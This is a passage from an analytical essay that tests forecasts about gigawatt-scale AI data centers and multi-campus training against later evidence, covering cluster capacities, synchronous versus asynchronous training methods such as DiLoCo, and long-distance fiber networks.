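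But that total combines chips from three owners. Oracle owns those in Abilene, and CoreWeave owns those at its own site. If the forecast covers all the computing that OpenAI can use, ownership doesn't matter. OpenAI had access to about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and probably passed 2 GW early in 2026. But Google was first on such a loose reading, since Knuhtsen and colleagues put the total capacity of Google's data centers at roughly 13 GW.

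Patel and colleagues almost certainly meant something narrower, the capacity of connected campuses, because their forecast directly follows a sentence about giant training jobs on such campuses. Epoch AI lists the two Fairwater campuses as parts of Microsoft's AI network but lists Abilene under Stargate. Without evidence that Abilene is on the same network, only the Fairwater campuses count as connected, and they have had about 1 GW since June 2026. Adding Arizona, which Microsoft also planned to connect, would bring the total to at most about 1.3 GW.

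By this standard the forecast hasn't come true. It still could, most likely in 2028, when Wisconsin's nine additional buildings should open. Microsoft's new site next to Abilene might make it come true sooner, in late 2027.

Other companies could reach gigawatt-scale training across several sites first. SpaceXAI has about 1.5 GW at its two Memphis sites. Amazon's Project Rainier, which supplies Anthropic, has an estimated 1,321 MW at New Carlisle and a campus in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and its New Carlisle entry. The two campuses together passed a gigawatt in March 2026, three months before the Fairwater pair. But Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of Rainier's chips were running finished models for users, so its total doesn't show how much power Anthropic could put into one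 training run.

The totals also don't show that Microsoft and OpenAI have overtaken Google in capacity. Counting Abilene, they are about 200 MW ahead of Google's two main regions, but adding western Council Bluffs would put Google ahead, and Google has other large campuses, such as Pryor. The differences are well within Epoch's margin of error.

### Clusters of 300,000 GPUs

The forecast of clusters with more than 300,000 GPUs "in the works for 2025" was correct if it meant only that companies would be building them. xAI was building Colossus 2 that year and Crusoe was building Abilene, and each site now has at least 400,000 GPUs.

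No single site had 300,000 GPUs running by the end of 2025. Colossus 1 came closest, with about 230,000. Counting the first 110,000 at Colossus 2, xAI had about 340,000 in Memphis by October, so the forecast came true in 2025 only if two sites count as one cluster. Colossus 2 was the first site to pass 300,000 alone, with about 440,000 by June 2026. Abilene reached about 300,000 in September. By then, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, it had about 200,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, in addition to the 100,000 GPUs in its first two buildings.

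New Carlisle had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips as early as October 2025. Each does about 60% as much computing as an H100 GPU, so together they were equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

The threshold was easier to reach when counted in H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had the equivalent of 471,000 H100s and Fairwater Atlanta had 388,000. Patel's prediction of a million in one cluster was much bolder. The largest site had less than half that number, and Colossus 2 became the first to pass a million about six months late. Atlanta, Abilene, the Arizona campus and another Microsoft site that Epoch calls Project Osmium together had about a million at the end of 2025, but there is no evidence that anyone used all four as a single cluster.

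## Whether training runs must be spread over several campuses

Google and OpenAI have trained models across more than one data center or cluster, but their published accounts don't establish that the sites were on separate campuses. Microsoft has built the kind of long-distance network that SemiAnalysis expected. The return to asynchronous training has been slower. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Google still described synchronous training as normal for leading models' pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

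### Why synchronous training is hard to stretch

A large model has billions or trillions of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In synchronous training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and repeat the same steps:

1. Each group processes its share of a batch of data.
2. It computes a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors on that share.
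3. All the groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group makes the same update, so the copies stay identical.

No group can go on until the exchange is complete, so a single chip that runs 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slower. Patel and colleagues cited a run at ByteDance in which slow chips gradually cut useful speed from 40% to 30% of the hardware's theoretical maximum. In a cluster of a million GPUs, that would be like leaving 250,000 idle. Failures can waste even more computing time. In a basic setup, one broken GPU among 100,000 forces all of them to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

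Distance adds to the wait. Light travels through fiber at about 208,000 km per second, so a signal takes 43.2 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, not counting delays in the equipment. The links also need a lot of bandwidth, because all the groups send their gradients at about the same time.

### Synchronizing less often

Patel and colleagues expected that in the near term developers would average results often between buildings less than 1 km apart, less often between campuses within 100 km of each other, and rarely between distant regions.

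The campuses don't need to be the same size. If one has 100,000 GPUs and another has 75,000, the smaller campus gets a batch about 75% as large, so both finish at about the same time. The average then has to weight each campus by its batch size, which gives the larger one 100/175, or about 57%, and the smaller one 43%.

In asynchronous training, the groups don't have to wait for one another. Computers called parameter servers hold the main copy of the model. Each group trains alone for a few steps, sends its changes to a server and downloads the latest version, much as programmers merge their work into a shared codebase. If training spanned several regions, local servers could merge changes frequently and pass the results to higher-level servers.

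In asynchronous training, groups may send changes based on outdated versions of the model, which can keep it from improving steadily. Google trained search and advertising models this way in the early 2010s, using parameter servers, but developers went back to synchronous training when newer kinds of models trained poorly asynchronously.

### How long an exchange takes

Patel and colleagues expected multi-campus clusters to train models with 100 trillion parameters or more. At 4 bytes per parameter, one copy of a 100-trillion-parameter model is 400 terabytes, or 3.2 petabits. They thought links could reach about 5 petabits per second between campuses in a region and 1 petabit per second between regions. The table compares a model of that size with one of 2 trillion parameters.

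| Link | 100 trillion parameters | 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Within a region, 5 petabits per second | 0.64 seconds | 0.013 seconds |
| Between regions, 1 petabit per second | 3.2 seconds | 0.064 seconds |

SemiAnalysis believed that latency, the delay due to distance, would eventually matter more than bandwidth, because extra fiber costs little once a company has dug the trench. But by its own figures, sending the larger model between regions takes 74 times as long as a coast-to-coast round trip, so bandwidth would have to grow 74-fold before the two delays were equal.

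Leading developers seldom disclose the sizes of their models, so it isn't clear whether anyone has trained one with 100 trillion parameters. In late 2025, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters. Epoch AI also believes that OpenAI made GPT-5 by doing more post-training, the training that follows pretraining, on a model smaller than GPT-4.5. Microsoft says its newest network can support models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters", but that describes the network's design and doesn't show that anyone has trained such a model.

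If leading models are much smaller than SemiAnalysis expected, developers have less need for asynchronous training. A model the size of Behemoth could synchronize between regions in well under a tenth of a second on the links SemiAnalysis envisioned.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses a detailed design for a synchronous 10 GW run to argue that splitting a run across campuses can be practical, but it concludes that developers will probably build multi-gigawatt single sites first.

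The design places data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber connects the data centers, which together pretrain a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in about 100 days.

The time available for each exchange depends on the batch size. Epoch estimates that batches larger than 1.1 billion tokens would bring little benefit. At that size, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch allows a quarter of a second per exchange, so that communication adds at most about 5% to the training time.

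At 16 bits per parameter, the sites have to send about 1.15 petabits around the ring for each update. Sending this takes about 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, and the distance adds 24 milliseconds. The total is within the limit even if the chips sit idle the whole time. But the design needs six times the bandwidth that SemiAnalysis expected between regions.

With slower links, the sites would have to synchronize less often. If SemiAnalysis's 100-trillion-parameter model also took 4.8 seconds per update, a 3.2-second exchange after every update would make training take two-thirds longer. To keep the delay below 5%, regions could exchange results at most once every 14 updates. Campuses within a region could do so every third update.

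Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build, and the servers another $150 billion. The network estimate leaves out the optical transceivers at the ends of each link. The design would need about 345,000 of them, but even at $10,000 each, they would add only about 1.4% to the cost of the buildings and servers.

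Epoch expects single sites first mainly because they are simpler and more flexible; cost and speed have little to do with it. Splitting a run adds long links that can fail, complicates saving progress and scheduling work, and requires permits in several states. A single campus also leaves more freedom to adopt future training methods that need heavy communication. Epoch expects companies to split runs only when they can't get enough power in one place, and to prefer several sites for clusters above 10 GW.

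### Whether power or coordination is the first limit

SemiAnalysis and Epoch disagree mostly about whether a developer will first run out of power at one site or struggle to coordinate several. The evidence at around a gigawatt supports Epoch's view. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have both passed that level, and the Wisconsin campus should have more than 2 GW in 2028.

Larger sites may be harder to power. According to Epoch, US requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take more than 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for one very large customer that might fail. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

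Whether a training run must be spread over several campuses also depends on how much power it needs. Epoch estimates that training Google's Gemini 2.5 took between 20 and 200 MW, most likely about 40 MW. A gigawatt campus could power several such runs at once, even at 200 MW each. But a company also needs chips to serve users and run experiments, and those free at a given moment may be at different sites.

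That seems to have happened to OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the computing power for the model "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company had to train it across several. The web notes *GPT 4.5* quote these remarks from an OpenAI discussion of the project. Tootoonchian said the next tenfold increase in scale would mainly need fault tolerance, which supports SemiAnalysis's emphasis on failures.

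### What Google and OpenAI have confirmed

Google's technical reports confirm that it has trained models synchronously across data centers. According to *Gemini* (2023), the chips within each group split up the Gemini Ultra model, and different groups processed different data. Google's network was fast enough to keep the groups synchronized.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar setup, with several pods of 8,960 TPUs "distributed across multiple datacenters". That phrase could refer to neighboring buildings, and Epoch suspects Google used two to four buildings close together, perhaps all at New Albany. The reports therefore don't confirm SemiAnalysis's account of synchronous training across whole campuses.

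*Gemini 2.5* also reports that failures interrupted training several times an hour. Google's software dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the rest. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the earlier method, and training then ran at about 97% of normal speed until the chips were available again. The TPUs spent 93.4% of the run computing. Synchronous training can therefore survive frequent failures, at least at this scale.

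OpenAI disclosed only that it used "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers" for GPT-4.5. Neither that statement nor Tootoonchian's remarks include the distance between the clusters. The clearest long-distance example is a May 2025 test by Nvidia, which, according to Epoch, trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. The test confirms that training can work over that distance, but the model was much smaller than the 100-trillion-parameter models in the forecast.

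### Microsoft's Fairwater network

Microsoft has gone furthest in describing separate campuses as one training system. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire, so a signal takes at least 11 milliseconds to make the round trip. A dedicated fiber network, the AI WAN (wide area network), connects them.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building data centers so far apart, and calls it "at this point necessary" to spread the work. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said developers need to be able to train across regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. These statements support SemiAnalysis's view of the limits on single sites, though Microsoft was also selling the network it had just built.

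Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, explained the plan in Dwarkesh Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Nadella said the goal was to combine computing power across sites for a large training job, and later use the same chips to generate training data and run finished models. The network therefore has uses beyond giant pretraining runs. Guthrie said a "one petabit network" would link the Atlanta building to another Fairwater site under construction nearby. That is a fifth of the bandwidth SemiAnalysis thought campuses in one region could reach.

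These statements describe what Microsoft designed the network to do, not a completed training run. When Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, the two Fairwater campuses could not yet have trained a model together at full scale, because the Wisconsin campus opened about five months later, according to Epoch.

OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training*, published in May 2026 after the Wisconsin campus opened, describes MRC, a network protocol that OpenAI developed with Microsoft, Nvidia and three other companies. MRC splits each transfer across hundreds of paths and avoids a failed path within microseconds. OpenAI uses it in Abilene and at Fairwater, and has trained several models with it. But the paper covers the networks that connect GPUs within a cluster, and doesn't mention a training run across both sites.

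Meta may also be preparing for multi-campus training. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) wrote in *Meta Superintelligence* that they believed Meta was connecting all the Prometheus sites in Ohio through a single high-bandwidth network. This too is evidence of capability, but it is weaker because it comes from SemiAnalysis rather than Meta.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, is much easier to spread over several sites. Copies of the model attempt tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A distant site can generate attempts on its own and send back the text and scores, which are tiny compared with a full set of gradients. The site needs an updated copy of the model only occasionally.

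*Meta Superintelligence* argues that data centers across the United States can contribute to post-training asynchronously. Epoch likewise expects a large share of future training compute to go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and treats a pure pretraining run as the hardest case to distribute.

SemiAnalysis's forecast looks better if generating attempts at distant sites counts as multi-campus training. But in 2024, Patel and colleagues gave a different reason for the return to asynchronous methods: the difficulty of keeping ever more GPUs synchronized. They also described the shift as a change in gradient descent, the process of updating the model, and generating attempts at distant sites doesn't require changing that process.

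### The return to asynchronous pretraining

Much of the research on pretraining across distant sites builds on DiLoCo, short for "Distributed Low-Communication", which dates from 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps before the sites compare results. If M sites start from the same parameters θ_old, and site m ends with θ_m, their average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m).

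A second optimizer then treats Δ as a gradient and updates the shared model. The original method cuts total communication by a factor of H, but it is still synchronous, because every site has to wait for the slowest one at each exchange.

Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) removed that wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects updates for one piece of the model at a time from whichever sites are ready, while the other sites keep training. It gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data. The researchers call this a parameter-server design and credit the 2012 work at Google that Patel and colleagues had suggested reviving.

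One Decoupled DiLoCo experiment trained a model with 5 billion parameters while simulating failures among 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for synchronous training with software that dropped failed chips. The models' average scores on text tests were 69.8 and 69.7. In other experiments, Decoupled DiLoCo matched standard training for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

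Another test showed that asynchronous updates can still hurt a model's performance. The researchers mixed faster and slower chips and let the central program proceed with results from as few as one of eight groups. The average score on image tests was 25.7, compared with 37.6 when the program waited for all eight. Adding a short grace period for late results raised the score to 37.0 without leaving chips idle.

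Google has also tried the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the whole model once at those speeds would take 38 to 96 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, and it finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization.

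These results support SemiAnalysis's technical argument, but the models are small. Behemoth has more than 160 times as many parameters as the model Google trained across four regions. Douillard still called tightly synchronized training "highly effective" for the best current models, and OpenAI's description of MRC refers repeatedly to synchronous pretraining. In July 2026, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described Google's work as research. In the original method, training can also become unstable if an exchange between sites fails, a weakness that *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (June 2026) addresses.

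The forecast was therefore wrong about timing, at least for OpenAI. Patel and colleagues believed the shift to asynchronous training was already under way in September 2024, but OpenAI was still pretraining synchronously 20 months later. One reason is that synchronous training improved. On OpenAI's networks, several links could fail briefly every minute without measurably slowing pretraining. Patel and colleagues also worried that Google's synchronous software would hold the company back if the industry made the shift, but Google has since developed one of the most advanced asynchronous systems.

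### Spending on long-distance fiber

SemiAnalysis expected training across distant sites to benefit telecom suppliers, writing that cloud companies "could potentially significantly hike their spending" on long-distance equipment. Microsoft's figures fit that expectation. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) reports more than 120,000 new fiber miles across the United States in one year, and *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* adds that this increased the company's total fiber mileage by over 25%. However, some of the fiber in the AI network was repurposed from fiber Microsoft had acquired years before.

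The telecom industry usually counts each strand of fiber separately, so the cables are probably shorter in total than the 120,000 fiber miles suggest. Along a single 700-mile route, that mileage would come to about 170 strands, or 85 pairs. Epoch's design uses about 120 pairs.

Microsoft's figures also don't show how much it spent. At Epoch's price of about $60,000 per kilometer, a new 700-mile route would cost roughly $68 million, excluding the equipment at each end. The fiber deals worth more than $10 billion that Dylan Patel cited in October 2024 would pay for over 160,000 km at that rate. The deals presumably covered much more than links between training sites, unless Epoch's prices are far too low. But $10 billion is only about 4% of what the buildings and servers in Epoch's 10 GW design would cost, so a boom in fiber sales might add very little to the cost of training.
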